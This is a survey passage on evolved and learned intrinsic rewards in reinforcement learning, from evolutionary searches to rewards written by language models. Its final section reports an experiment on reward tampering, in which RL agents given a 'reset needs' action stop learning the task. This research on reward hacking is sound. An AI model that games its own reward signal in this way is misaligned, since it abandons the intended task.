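Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, used the task reward only as fitness, as in Capture the Flag. The search received the episode's total task reward at the end, and the agent learned only from an evolved formula that gave a reward at every step.

Each formula was a tree of simple operations, such as addition, cosine, maximum and "if this is positive, use that". It turned the agent's observations and action into a number. Mutation replaced one branch of a tree with a random one, and crossover swapped branches between two trees. In the experiments on simulated robots, half of a population of 50 agents learned from such formulas. The other half had no reward, and evolution changed the weights of their policies directly. Both halves stored their experience in a shared memory, which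 the learning agents could train on.

The mixed population clearly beat direct evolution alone on three of the four simulated robots. Direct evolution learned slightly faster on the simplest one, a swimmer. Agents with only the evolved formulas did poorly on these robots but reached the maximum score in two simple video games, Catcher and PixelCopter.

Sheikh and colleagues also tested the mixed population on short football scenarios. It did as well as IMPALA, an established algorithm that learned from the detailed task reward, in scenarios with an empty goal. IMPALA did slightly better when three attackers faced a defender and a goalkeeper.

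The method needed 150 million frames of experience for each simulated robot. Sheikh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary deep reinforcement learning with a detailed task reward is more efficient. The only such agent in their robot experiments also had a hand-designed curiosity reward, and it failed on all four robots.

One advantage of the formulas is that people can read them. Sheikh and colleagues printed an example from PixelCopter, a game about steering a helicopter past obstacles. It has 22 operations, compared with 5,634 adjustable numbers in the curiosity method they tested against. They did not claim to understand it, but it can be simplified by hand. Its last step takes the smaller of two numbers: a tenth of the action's code, and the result of a test that gives 1 if two quantities are equal and 0 if they are not. One of these quantities is never above 0 and the other is never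 below it. They can be equal only if both are exactly 0, which requires an action code of 0. The whole formula therefore reduces to

$$r=\min(a/10,\ 0),$$

where $a$ is the action's code. If the game numbers its actions from 0 upwards, as is usual, the reward is always 0 and could not have taught an agent anything. Either the printed formula differs from the one that ran, or its agent owed its place in the population to something other than its reward. In a population that shares experience and keeps whichever agents score well, a useless reward can survive for a while, much as a poor set of reward weights could spread with a strong network in Capture the Flag.

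### Learning the reward by gradients

In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) kept the two nested searches of Singh and colleagues but used calculus for the outer one instead of trying many reward functions. Their method calculates how a small change to the current reward function would alter what the agent learns, and whether the agent would then earn more task reward.

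Let $\theta$ be the weights of the agent's policy and $\eta$ the weights of a network that computes its intrinsic reward. The agent learns from the sum $r^{\text{ex}}+\lambda\, r^{\text{in}}_\eta$, where $\lambda$ is a fixed mixing weight. Each round has two updates:

$$\theta'=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta J^{\text{ex}+\text{in}}(\theta),\qquad \eta'=\eta+\beta\,\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}}(\theta').$$

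$J^{\text{ex}+\text{in}}$ is the expected total of both rewards, $J^{\text{ex}}$ is the expected total of the task reward alone, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The first update is ordinary learning. The second improves the reward network, but $\eta$ affects the task reward only by changing the new policy $\theta'$. The chain rule splits that effect into two factors:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}}=\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{ex}}\ \nabla_\eta\theta'.$$

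The right factor measures how the new policy would have changed if the intrinsic reward had been slightly different. The left factor measures how that change in the policy would affect the task reward.

An episode with a single decision shows what this does. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and receives task reward $R$. For a small step size, the change to the reward network is then approximately

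$$\Delta\eta\approx\alpha\beta\lambda\,R\,\big\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big\|^2\,\nabla_\eta r^{\text{in}}_\eta(s,a).$$

The last factor is the direction that raises the intrinsic reward for this action, and everything before it except $R$ is positive or zero. A good result therefore raises the intrinsic reward for the action, and a bad one lowers it. In longer episodes, $R$ is the discounted task reward that follows, so early actions can become rewarding because of what they lead to. This resembles secondary reward, although it comes from the reward function, not the value function.

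Zheng and colleagues set the mixing weight $\lambda$ by hand rather than having the method learn it. In Atari games, they tried six values from 0.003 to 0.05 and reported the best for each game. In the robot tasks, they set it to 1 and multiplied the task reward by 0.01. The network could make its intrinsic reward smaller, but its output had to stay between −1 and 1, so the designers set the upper limit on how much that reward could count.

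Agents did better with the learned reward than with the game score alone in all 15 Atari games, and by more than 10% in nine. Some of this improvement may be luck, because Zheng and colleagues tried 24 combinations of settings for the learned reward in each game but left the ordinary agent's settings unchanged. In tests on five simulated robots, which received the task reward only every 20 steps, they did not tune the settings for each robot. The learned reward helped four of the robots and made the fifth, the ant, perform worse.

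They also trained the robots on the learned intrinsic reward alone. Three did about as well as with both rewards, one did worse and one did better. By this stage the intrinsic reward evidently contained much of the information in the task reward.

### From exploring to exploiting within one life

The 2018 reward depended only on the current observation and action, so it could not depend on whether a place was new or familiar. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, a second study by Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019), gave the reward network a memory of the agent's whole life, including its task rewards. Each life began with a random policy and contained many episodes. The agent learned only from the network's output, and the network learned to maximise the task reward over the complete life. Nobody set a weight for mixing a reward for exploring with a reward for success, because one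 network had to produce both.

In the Empty Rooms world, the agent has a lifetime of 200 episodes to look for an invisible goal, which stays in the same place throughout. Until the agent found the goal, the learned reward encouraged it to visit new places. Afterwards, the reward encouraged it to return to the goal instead of exploring. Two hand-designed bonuses, one for rarely visited places and one for surprises, kept drawing the agent away after it had found the goal.

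The Random ABC world makes it possible to calculate the value of exploring. A room contains three objects, A, B and C, and an episode ends when the agent reaches one. At the start of each life, the program draws the reward for A at random between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. These rewards stay fixed for 50 episodes. An agent that always chooses C gets 0.25 per episode on average. The better of A and C gives about 0.40 on average, but the agent has to try A to find out whether it is better.

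Trying A lowers the agent's reward by 0.25 on average, because it gives up C for one episode. It gains about 0.15 in every later episode, so trying A is worthwhile if at least two more episodes follow. Over a whole life, trying both A and C and then keeping to the better one earns about 19.3, compared with 12.5 for always choosing C. These figures leave out the time the agent needs to learn to reach the objects. The learned reward produced nearly this behaviour. It encouraged the agent to visit A and C in the first few episodes, then whichever had turned out better, and it discouraged visits to B throughout.

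The calculation also shows why the measure of success matters. Trying A looks like a mistake within a single episode, because A is worth 0 on average and C is worth 0.25. When Zheng and colleagues trained the reward network to maximise task reward per episode instead of over the agent's lifetime, agents did worse in this world and two others. Removing the network's memory made agents do worse in every world.

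In another version, A and C swapped rewards every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the learned reward turned negative for the behaviour that still worked. This made the agent's choices more random, and it adapted quickly after the swap. A rule that only shifts from exploring to exploiting, like Alet and colleagues' combiner, could not prepare an agent for repeated changes in this way.

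Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the learned reward would work for other learners. They reversed the effects of the agent's movement actions, added diagonal moves, and replaced the learning method with Q-learning. The reward remained useful in all three cases because it depended on where the agent went, not on how it got there. A competing method called RL², which passes on a complete learned policy, did better than the learned reward under the original conditions but poorly when the movements were reversed.

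### What evolution and gradients each require

An evolutionary search gets one number from each candidate's lifetime, its fitness, while a gradient indicates how to change every weight in the reward network. Gradients therefore make it practical to train a network with thousands of weights, although Zheng and colleagues still ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the network 200,000 times.

However, every step from the reward to the agent's later behaviour must be differentiable. The computer must also store each policy update to trace its effects back. An agent's lifetime can contain thousands of updates, and Zheng and colleagues could trace only five at a time. Such a short window would, on its own, undervalue exploration, which lowers reward at first and raises it later. They therefore trained a second network to estimate how much task reward the agent would earn in the rest of its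 lifetime.

Evolution needs only the agent's final score, however long the agent lives. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches directly in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They searched for a learning rule, which determines how experience changes the policy, and left the task reward unchanged. The rule took the agent's age and lifespan as inputs.

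Jackson and colleagues' evolutionary method adds random noise to the current rule to make one variant and subtracts the same noise to make another. An agent trains for a whole lifetime with each variant, and the rule moves towards the variant that did better. They tested both variants in a pair on the same task, so that the worse one could not win just because its task was easier.

Agents with the evolved rule varied their behaviour for longer when they lived longer. With gradients, the rule followed nearly the same schedule whatever the length of life, and agents earned less at every length. A second evolved rule was trained only on a simplified Space Invaders, but it also worked well on simulated robots. Early in life, it tended to make agents more likely to repeat whatever they tried, and at the end of life it tended to make them less likely to do so.

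Jackson and colleagues suggest that gradient methods with a short window may be unable to discover far-sighted rules. But Zheng and colleagues used a window of only five updates, and their learned rewards did balance exploring and exploiting over a life. This may be because their method also estimated future task reward, or because their problem was easier, since all lives in each of their worlds had the same length. Jackson and colleagues' comparison did not include a gradient method that estimates future task reward.

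Evolution can also search where no gradient exists. Adding an operation to one of Alet and colleagues' programs is a discrete change, so there is no gradient to guide the choice of operation. Their method chooses the program with a gradient-free search and uses gradients to train the networks inside it during each agent's life. The drawbacks are that testing a program can take a lot of computation and that a small change can ruin it.

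### Reward schedules and learning rules since 2025

The closest recent successor to the combiner is the schedule of weights that Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba evolved in 2026 for three intrinsic rewards. These reward any action that changes something (agency), reaching rarely visited states (novelty), and being close to the goal (reactivity). The search set each weight at five points in training, 15 numbers in all. The task reward always counted in full, so no evolved schedule could leave it out at first, as Alet and colleagues' combiner does.

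Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba used four evolutionary algorithms to evolve schedules of reward weights in two grid worlds where the agent has to find a key. All the schedules favoured novelty at first but differed in what came next. In the harder world, the best schedule moved to reactivity in the last third of training and scored 0.744, compared with 0.668 for the task reward alone. The other three ended with novelty still the largest weight, but they also scored higher than the task reward alone. In the easier world, the best schedule scored 0.902 against 0.871, while two others scored 0.266 because their agents failed completely in seven of ten runs.

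These failures probably arose because the search judged every candidate schedule by a single training run with the same random numbers, so a schedule could win by suiting that run. In the easier world, evolution never improved on the best of the first 12 schedules, which were generated at random.

Equal, constant weights scored 0 in both worlds, possibly because the agent receives rewards for agency and reactivity at every step until the episode ends, so it may earn more by delaying success.

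Other recent work searches for the whole learning rule instead of just the reward. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used gradients to discover a rule called DiscoRL. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), DiscoRL matches or beats human-designed rules on the Atari, Procgen and Crafter game benchmarks. A discovered rule can change how an agent explores without adding to its reward, so there may be no intrinsic reward to weigh against the task reward.

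*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, 2026) evolved learning rules as complete programs. Random edits would break most such programs, so a language model proposed the changes. The best rules were competitive with established algorithms, even though the researchers banned standard components such as value estimates that build on other estimates. Each candidate needed 25 training runs, and one generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors.

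Some searches still target the reward. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) applies a similar method to agents that learn by imitating an expert. The evolved code takes a score for how expert-like the agent's behaviour is and converts it into a reward.

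## Reward code evolved by language models (2023 to 2026)

The searches that produced PushGP rewards and curiosity programs had almost no information about what a sensible reward for a task looks like. Since 2023, researchers have instead used a large language model, which has learned from huge amounts of text and code, to write candidate rewards. The model reads a description of the task and proposes a reward function as a program, much as a human engineer would.

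### How the loop works

*Eureka* (2023), by Ma, Liang and colleagues, started this line of work, and most later methods compare themselves with it. One run goes like this:

1. The language model GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what can be measured, such as the positions of a robot's fingers. It writes 16 reward functions.
2. A new agent learns from each reward function by PPO, starting with nothing learned.
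3. The program scores each agent by the task's own measure, for example whether a drawer is open.
4. GPT-4 receives the code of the best reward, together with a list of how the task score and each term of the reward changed during training. It then writes 16 revised versions.
5. After five rounds, the best reward found so far is the result.

Ma and colleagues took their problem statement from Singh and colleagues, so the parts of their method correspond closely to those of the earlier framework. The task score is the fitness function, the code is the reward function, and PPO does the inner learning. The language model and the selection step make up the outer search.

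The main difference is that PushGP mutates candidates at random, while GPT-4 can use feedback showing that a term hardly changed during training to rewrite that term. When the feedback contained only task scores, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%. Two rounds of 16 candidates, with revision in the second, also did better than 32 first attempts.

### Compared with rewards written by experts

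Ma and colleagues tested the method on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including 20 tasks for a pair of human-like hands. The evolved rewards matched or beat those written by the tasks' designers on 24 of the 29. The average improvement was 52%, with a few extreme scores capped. The designers had tuned the PPO settings to suit their own rewards, which put the evolved ones at a disadvantage. But the search could try 400 candidates per task, over five separate runs, before one of them was compared with the designers' single published reward.

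Ma and colleagues also measured how closely the evolved rewards agreed with the experts' rewards. They calculated both rewards for every step of an agent's training and correlated the two sets of values. Most of the evolved rewards correlated only weakly with the experts', and the correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. In a few cases the correlation was negative, although the evolved reward worked better. Ma and colleagues conclude that the method can discover principles of reward design that go against human intuition.

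The code they printed suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that two rewards can encourage the same things but correlate poorly if their terms are scaled differently. One of the negative cases, with a correlation of −0.30, is a robot arm that has to open a cabinet drawer. Its evolved reward has three terms, for a gripper near the handle, for both fingers near the handle, and for how far the drawer is open. The experts' reward apparently used much the same quantities, since Ma and colleagues modelled a rival method's building blocks on it and chose hand distance and drawer extension. In the evolved reward, the third term is much larger than the others. If $x$ is how far the drawer is open, this term is $e^{20x}$, which rises from 1 when the drawer is shut to about 2,440 at 0.39, where the drawer counts as open. The other two terms never exceed 1.

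The other printed example, with a correlation of −0.26, seems to contain a mistake. A robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and the code compares the two orientations by a number that is 1 or −1 when they match and 0 when they are half a turn apart. Both signs occur because the simulator can write any orientation in two equivalent ways. The orientation term of the reward is about 1.65 when this number is −1, but exactly 1 when it is either 1 or 0. The agent can therefore get as much reward for an object half a turn off as for one in the right orientation. The agent still beat the experts' result, so this reward, like some in Batali and Grundy's small worlds, was useful even though it misrepresented fitness.

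Ma and colleagues also started some searches from the experts' rewards. In a task where two hands pour water from a kettle, the success rate was 11% with the experts' reward and 91% with the best revision after one round. The researchers suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are worse at turning them into a reward.

### Cheaper tests and specialised roles

Training an agent for every candidate reward takes a lot of compute. *EvoNav* (2026), by Zhao, Hua and colleagues, reduces the compute needed by testing rewards in three stages. The task is to steer a robot through a crowd of up to 20 simulated people.

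The first stage ranks 1,000 recorded paths by simple rules that favour success and progress over collisions, then checks how closely each candidate reward reproduces that ranking, without training any agents. After ten generations, the eight surviving rewards go through 16 rounds of short training runs with a small agent, and the language model revises each reward after every round. Only the last three rounds use full training, of ten million steps per agent. Zhao and colleagues estimate that a search costs $4.81, compared with $18.02 for CARD, another method based on a language model.

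| Source of reward | Robot reached its goal | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand (CrowdNav++) | 89.4% | 7.9% |
| Eureka | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| CARD | 91.4% | 6.1% |
| EvoNav | 93.2% | 4.5% |

The robot trained with EvoNav's reward did worse on one measure, spending 7.7% of its time in places where people were about to walk, compared with 4.2% for the robot trained with the hand-written reward.

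The first stage also restricts what the search can find, because it measures whether a reward agrees with success instead of whether it helps an agent learn. A reward for opening boxes that are still empty would probably fail such a test even if it helped an agent learn, because opening them brings no immediate success.

*R2E* (2026), by Chang, Liu and colleagues, trains an agent on every candidate but gives the language model three roles. The Explorer proposes unusual rewards, the Guardian makes cautious repairs to the best one, and the Evolver combines two good ones. All three draw on a pool of the five best rewards found so far, whereas Eureka passes on only the best from the previous round. The Explorer produces 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none in the fifth.

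Chang and colleagues compared methods on six robot tasks, scaling scores so that 0 is the result of learning from the task score alone and 1 is the result of learning from the experts' reward. R²E averaged 2.49, against 1.46 for Eureka and 2.15 for RF-Agent, the best earlier method they tested. An agent may learn very little from a fitness-based reward. On the drawer task, success was 0% with the task score, 12% with the experts' reward, 38% with Eureka and 100% with R²E. All the methods used the same language model, Qwen3-Max. With it, Eureka did worse than the experts' reward on one of the robot hand tasks, although Ma and colleagues had reported that Eureka did at least as well as the experts' reward on that task. The advantage over experts evidently depends on the language model or on luck in the search.

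Another variant, *MLREF* (2026), evolves separate reward modules and adds them together in different combinations, so a useful term can be kept even after the program it first appeared in is discarded.

### The terms of one evolved reward

Chang and colleagues printed a complete evolved reward for a task in which two hands must lift a pot by its handles to a target position. Success means getting the pot within 0.05 of the target. The reward has six terms:

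| Term | What earns the reward | Maximum per step |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Hands close to the handles | 1.3 |
| Upward | Pot rising while below the target | 0.84 |
| Goal | Pot close to the target | 1.5 |
| Stability | Pot nearly still, close to the target | 1.4 |
| Symmetry | Both hands equally far from their handles | 0.5 |
| Efficiency | Hands close to the handles | 0.4 |

No term specifically rewards success, although the goal and stability terms are largest when the pot rests at the target. The grasp, upward and efficiency terms reward progress. A comment in the code says the efficiency term discourages unnecessary hand movement, but the term measures the distance from the hands to the handles, so it is a second reward for grasping. Only the symmetry term can be earned without any progress, because the hands can be far from the handles as long as their distances are equal. No term rewards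 novelty or exploration.

The first reward in this search, written before any selection, had terms for grasping, closeness to the target and stability, but agents that learned from it never succeeded. This was probably because the stability term added up to 0.5 per step for keeping the pot still anywhere, including on the table. Moving the pot at a speed of 0.5 without turning it would have lowered the agent's reward by about 0.3 per step, while reducing its distance to the target from 0.5 to 0.4 would have raised the closeness term by only about 0.02. The Explorer later limited the stability reward to the area near the target and added the reward for upward movement. The search therefore kept the original ideas and corrected when and how much each one counted, as Ma and colleagues' view of human designers would suggest.

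### Do exploration bonuses appear unasked?

Language models add reward terms that the task description doesn't mention. When asked to make a humanoid robot run as fast as possible, GPT-4 also rewarded an upright posture and then penalised energy use. These terms affect how the robot runs but don't reward it for trying anything new. *LERO* (2025), which evolves rewards for teams of agents, prints an example that likewise combines distance to a target with a fixed bonus of 10.

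A language model may not write an exploration bonus even when asked for exploration. The Explorer's instructions call for "exploratory or high-variance reward terms", but the pot-lifting reward it wrote has terms for grasping, lifting, upward movement, stability and symmetry.

This may reflect the format more than the usefulness of exploration. In Eureka and R²E, the instructions restrict the reward function to variables that the simulator already provides. The function has no memory of its own, so it generally can't detect whether the agent has been somewhere before. The bonus that helped the planner find worms would be very difficult to write in this form.

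*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), by Wang, Tang and colleagues, used agents that had to find keys and unlock doors in small grid worlds. The reward function could store information until the end of each episode, so it could have included a bonus for entering new squares. But the common patterns were one-time bonuses for events such as picking up a key, and rewards for getting closer to something. The closest thing to a novelty reward was an occasional penalty for stagnation.

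One of these rewards did encourage activity for its own sake, by giving the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time. So a reward that most definitions would call intrinsic can appear without anyone asking for it, but here it was a fault to fix in the next revision.

When a language model supplies an intrinsic reward, researchers have usually asked it for one. *LLM-Driven Intrinsic Motivation for Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prompts a language model for an intrinsic reward at every step and adds it to the task reward and a separate novelty bonus. The researchers set the weights of the model's reward and the novelty bonus.

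Those weights can greatly affect success. Wang, Tang and colleagues tested random network distillation, the hand-designed novelty bonus described earlier, in a small world that agents solved 99.8% of the time without it. Adding the bonus with a weight of 0.1 reduced success to 13%, but with a weight of 0.01 success was 100%. In a larger world, rewards written by a language model led to 58% success, and adding the novelty bonus reduced this to 0.1%. An outer search could look for a better weight or discard the bonus.

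### What the prompt and the training text supply

When a term turns up in the winner of a blind search, selection is a likely reason, although a useless term can survive by chance. A language model may write the same term because it has read many human-written rewards that contain it. To judge what selection contributed, we need to know how common the term was before selection:

$$\frac{P(\text{term}\mid\text{kept})}{P(\text{term})}=\frac{P(\text{kept}\mid\text{term})}{P(\text{kept})}.$$

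Suppose 90% of all candidates reward closeness to the goal, and so do all those that the search keeps. The ratio is 1.1, so having the term is associated with only a slightly better chance of being kept. If a novelty term appeared in 2% of candidates and 10% of those kept, the ratio would be 5. This would be much stronger evidence that the term helps, even though few of the winners have it. (A term can also benefit from the company of other good terms, so the surest test is to remove it and train new agents.)

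Ma and colleagues point out that their benchmarks appeared around or after the end of GPT-4's training data, so that data probably contained little about these exact tasks. But robot hands, drawers and running humanoids were familiar subjects in robotics long before that. Their general instructions also give GPT-4 a hint, because the example reward function takes an object's position and a goal position as inputs.

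EvoNav's instructions go much further, listing progress toward the goal and collision avoidance as aims, and later adding safety, efficiency and stability. Zhao and colleagues report that the evolved rewards penalize detours and closeness to people, and strengthen the pull toward the goal near the end. The broad aims came from the prompt, and the search mainly contributed details, such as making the pull depend on distance.

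The search also started from a hand-written reward that, as printed, contains an error. The term meant to reward progress grows with the robot's distance from its starting point, in any direction. A robot seven metres from the start would receive more at each step than the 10 it gets for reaching the goal, so the search had to improve on this part of the hand-written reward.

Prompts can protect terms from selection too. R²E's Guardian has instructions to adjust ineffective terms instead of deleting them, and its Evolver must normally keep at least one working term from each parent. Rules like these may explain why the double reward for grasping survived in the pot-lifting task.

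Wang, Tang and colleagues measured how much a language model's instructions affect the rewards it writes. In one grid world, revising rewards from performance figures alone led to 11.5% success. Adding a fixed list of common mistakes to avoid raised this to 70.7%. Adding automatic warnings about the current reward raised it to 86.7%, but with ten runs per condition, this last gain could be due to chance. In another world, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro received full instructions, and its first rewards led to 99.5% success, which left almost no room for improvement through selection.

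A search can avoid this influence by leaving out the language model. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) does this by searching over twelve numbers that define the reward. People still choose the formula that uses them, but no language model affects which values the search tries.

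## Evolved drives on a new task and with a new shortcut (2026)

In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (November 2026), Chase Metoyer searched over twelve numbers that describe a set of drives. The agent earns reward by reducing these drives. Like Alet and colleagues, Metoyer tested the winning reward on a task that the search had not used. Metoyer also tested it with an added action that let the agent satisfy its drives without doing anything useful.

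### Four needs and twelve numbers

The agents live in small grid worlds with keys, doors and boxes. Each agent has four needs, and a different event relieves each one: seeing a view that is new in that episode, picking up an object, dropping an object, and toggling (opening, closing or unlocking a door, or opening a box).

A need is a number between 0 and 1. It starts every episode at 0.5, falls when its event happens, and may grow again over time, as hunger does. Three numbers define it:

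- The weight, between −1 and 1, sets how much the need matters.
- The relief sets how far one event lowers the need.
- The refill rate sets how much the need grows at each step, and can be zero.

If $h_k$ is the level of need $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight, the agent's total drive is

$$V(h)=\sum_{k} w_k h_k^2,$$

and its intrinsic reward is the fall in drive from one step to the next:

$$r_t=V(h_t)-V(h_{t+1}).$$

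If the need to pick things up has a weight of 0.632 and one pickup lowers that need from 0.5 to 0, the agent receives a reward of 0.632 × 0.25 = 0.158. With a negative weight, the same pickup would reduce the agent's reward.

This is close to Hull's theory, though a need for new views is the kind of drive that White thought hardly deserved the name.

### Why the total has a limit

Over an episode of $T$ steps, the rewards add up to

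$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[V(h_t)-V(h_{t+1})\big]=V(h_0)-V(h_T).$$

In the total, every drive between the first and the last cancels, as the potentials do in a shaping reward. If all the weights are positive, the drive can't fall below 0, so the total can't exceed $V(h_0)$, the drive at the start. This limit is 0.64 for the reward that won the CMA-ES search, while solving a task quickly earns a task reward of nearly 1.

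A need that refills doesn't raise the limit. Under the winning reward function, an agent that sees nothing new for 100 steps loses a total of about 0.08 reward in small amounts as its need for new views grows. The next new view restores that 0.08, so the agent gains nothing by letting the need build up.

Discounting doesn't raise the limit either. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the total becomes

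$$V(h_0)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,V(h_t),$$

where $c_t$ is $\gamma^{T-1}$ for the last step and $(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{t-1}$ for each step before it. None of these coefficients is negative.

The agent's return is in effect $V(h_0)$ minus a penalty for every step on which its needs go unmet. Relieving them early raises the return, but never above $V(h_0)$.

### The search

Metoyer searched for rewards on two tasks, a very small version of the varied environments that Niekum and colleagues recommended. In DoorKey, the agent has to take a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In UnlockPickup, it has to unlock a door and pick up a box from the room behind it. The agent can carry only one object, so it has to put down the key before picking up the box.

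The held-out task, KeyCorridor, has several closed doors. The agent has to fetch a key from a side room, unlock another door and pick up a ball.

Agents were trained with PPO on the task reward plus the intrinsic reward for about two million steps. A candidate's fitness was its learning area, which is the agents' success rate averaged over all of training. An agent that fails for the first half of training and then always succeeds has a learning area of about 0.5.

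Two methods each tried 120 candidates to find good values for the twelve numbers. CMA-ES ran for 12 generations of ten, concentrating each new generation around the candidates that had done well. Random search drew all 120 from a list fixed in advance.

Each candidate went through three training runs per task, each with different random numbers. The three best candidates from each method then went through ten new runs per task, and the one with the highest score in those runs became that method's winner. This took 1,560 runs, and the final tests took another 340. Computing for the whole study cost about $29.

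Metoyer posted the search plan in a public repository on 28 October 2026, before the first search run. The plan fixed in advance the code, the rule for choosing the winners and every statistical test of the final results, so nobody could choose the tests to suit the results. No earlier search in this field had ruled this out so explicitly.

### Two different winners

The next table shows the reward each winner gives for the first event of each kind if the need is still at its starting level.

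| Event | CMA-ES winner | Random-search winner |
|---|---|---|
| New view | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Pickup | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Drop | 0.24 | slightly below 0 |
| Toggle | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the CMA-ES winner, the need for new views is the only one that refills, so the agent is rewarded for only one pickup, one drop and one toggle per episode. The random-search winner mostly rewards new views and the first toggle.

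During the search, the eventual CMA-ES winner scored 0.692, compared with 0.610 for the random-search winner. In the new runs, the CMA-ES winner fell to 0.596 and the random-search winner rose to 0.632. All three CMA-ES finalists scored lower in the new runs than during the search, and all three random-search finalists scored higher.

Luck in the first few runs would explain the fall, but the random-search finalists should then have fallen too, because they were also the best of 120. The new runs used different random numbers, which may have suited some candidates better than others. Metoyer did not test either explanation.

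Random search may have kept up because the problem was easy to search. Random candidates with a positive weight on toggling had an average fitness of 0.204, compared with 0.068 for those with a negative weight. The pattern was the same for pickups, and candidates did somewhat better if neither need refilled. A random candidate has about a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four choices right, so 120 draws should include seven or eight that do.

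### Results on the training tasks and the held-out task

The final tests used 20 new runs for each reward and task. They included a simple novelty bonus and a satiation reward that Metoyer had designed by hand for an earlier study. The table gives the average learning area, followed by the number of runs out of 20 that solved the task. A run solved the task if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time at the end of training.

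| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Random-search winner | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| CMA-ES winner | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Satiation reward | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

On both training tasks, the CMA-ES winner beat the task reward alone and the novelty bonus. Metoyer had also predicted that it would beat the random-search winner, but that prediction failed on both tasks. On DoorKey it was slightly behind, and on UnlockPickup its lead of 0.055 could easily be due to chance ($p=0.19$).

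On the held-out task, all three predictions were correct. The CMA-ES winner beat the task reward alone, the novelty bonus and the random-search winner. Agents trained with it solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs, but this count understates what they learned, since their success rate averaged 46% over all of training. With the task reward alone, the average was below 1%.

The comparison with novelty is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search had adjusted all twelve numbers of the winning rewards while the novelty bonus kept one fixed weight. Wang, Tang and colleagues found that the weight of such a bonus can make the difference between success and failure.

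The two winners did about equally well in training but differed on KeyCorridor. One possible explanation is the reward for dropping things, because the agent has to put down the key before it can take the ball. But UnlockPickup also requires a drop, and the CMA-ES winner had no clear advantage there. Among the random candidates, those that rewarded drops did slightly worse than those that penalised them.

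The satiation reward did much better than either winner on KeyCorridor, solving it in all 20 runs. But its designer had tailored it to that task by counting only picking up a key and opening the locked door, whereas the evolved rewards counted any object and any door. On UnlockPickup, where it had no such advantage, its learning area was about a fifth of the CMA-ES winner's.

Metoyer suggests that the evolved reward may have rewarded the agent for toggling the wrong door. The agent has to open the side room to get the key, which uses up the need to toggle for the rest of the episode. The satiation reward applied only to the locked door, and the need to open that door kept growing until the agent did. The records did not include door events, so this remains a guess. The experiment also can't separate the effect of rewarding the right door from the effect of a need that refills.

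### A free way to satisfy the needs

Reward tampering means raising the reward signal by acting on what produces it instead of doing what it was meant to encourage. To test for it, Metoyer trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES winner and changed one of their seven actions, which normally does nothing, so that it set all four needs to zero. Tom Everitt and colleagues call this tampering with the reward function's input, because it changes the needs that the function reads but not the function itself.

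A reset on the first step earns an intrinsic reward of 0.64, the most an agent can get in an episode. Because this reward was positive, the published plan predicted that learning would collapse. The average learning area fell from 0.829 without the reset to 0.136 with it, and the number of runs that solved the task fell from 20 to 4. Agents with the reset apparently did worse than agents with no intrinsic reward, which had averaged 0.286 in separate runs.

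They gave up a task reward of nearly 1 in most episodes for only slightly more intrinsic reward. Intrinsic reward averaged 0.637 per episode with the reset and 0.592 without it.

The agents did not press the reset compulsively. Late in training they used it on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from choosing at random among seven actions. Their choices overall stayed fairly random, so they never really learned the task.

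### Why the agents stopped learning

The agents would have earned more by solving the task. In 200 DoorKey layouts that Metoyer had examined earlier, the shortest solution took at most 26 steps. Under the evolved reward, an agent that reset its needs once and then took the shortest route would collect a discounted total of at least about 1.4. An agent that fails the task can't collect more than 0.64.

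The earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), found the same pattern with the satiation reward. Agents solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 runs with a free reset, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They solved an easier version of KeyCorridor in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. There too, solving the task would have earned more than any way of failing it. Limiting the reward therefore removes the incentive to abandon the task but doesn't ensure that an agent learns it.

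Part of the explanation may be that a reset removes the rewards that guide the agent. The evolved reward function rewards picking up the key and opening the door only if the agent's needs for them remain. An untrained agent that acts at random resets its needs within about seven steps on average, usually before finding the key. Neither event then gives any reward for the rest of the episode.

Without this guidance, the agent would have little more than the task reward, so it should do about as well as an agent without intrinsic reward. It did worse, so the reset must also have interfered with learning from the task reward, unless the different random numbers in the two sets of runs explain the gap.

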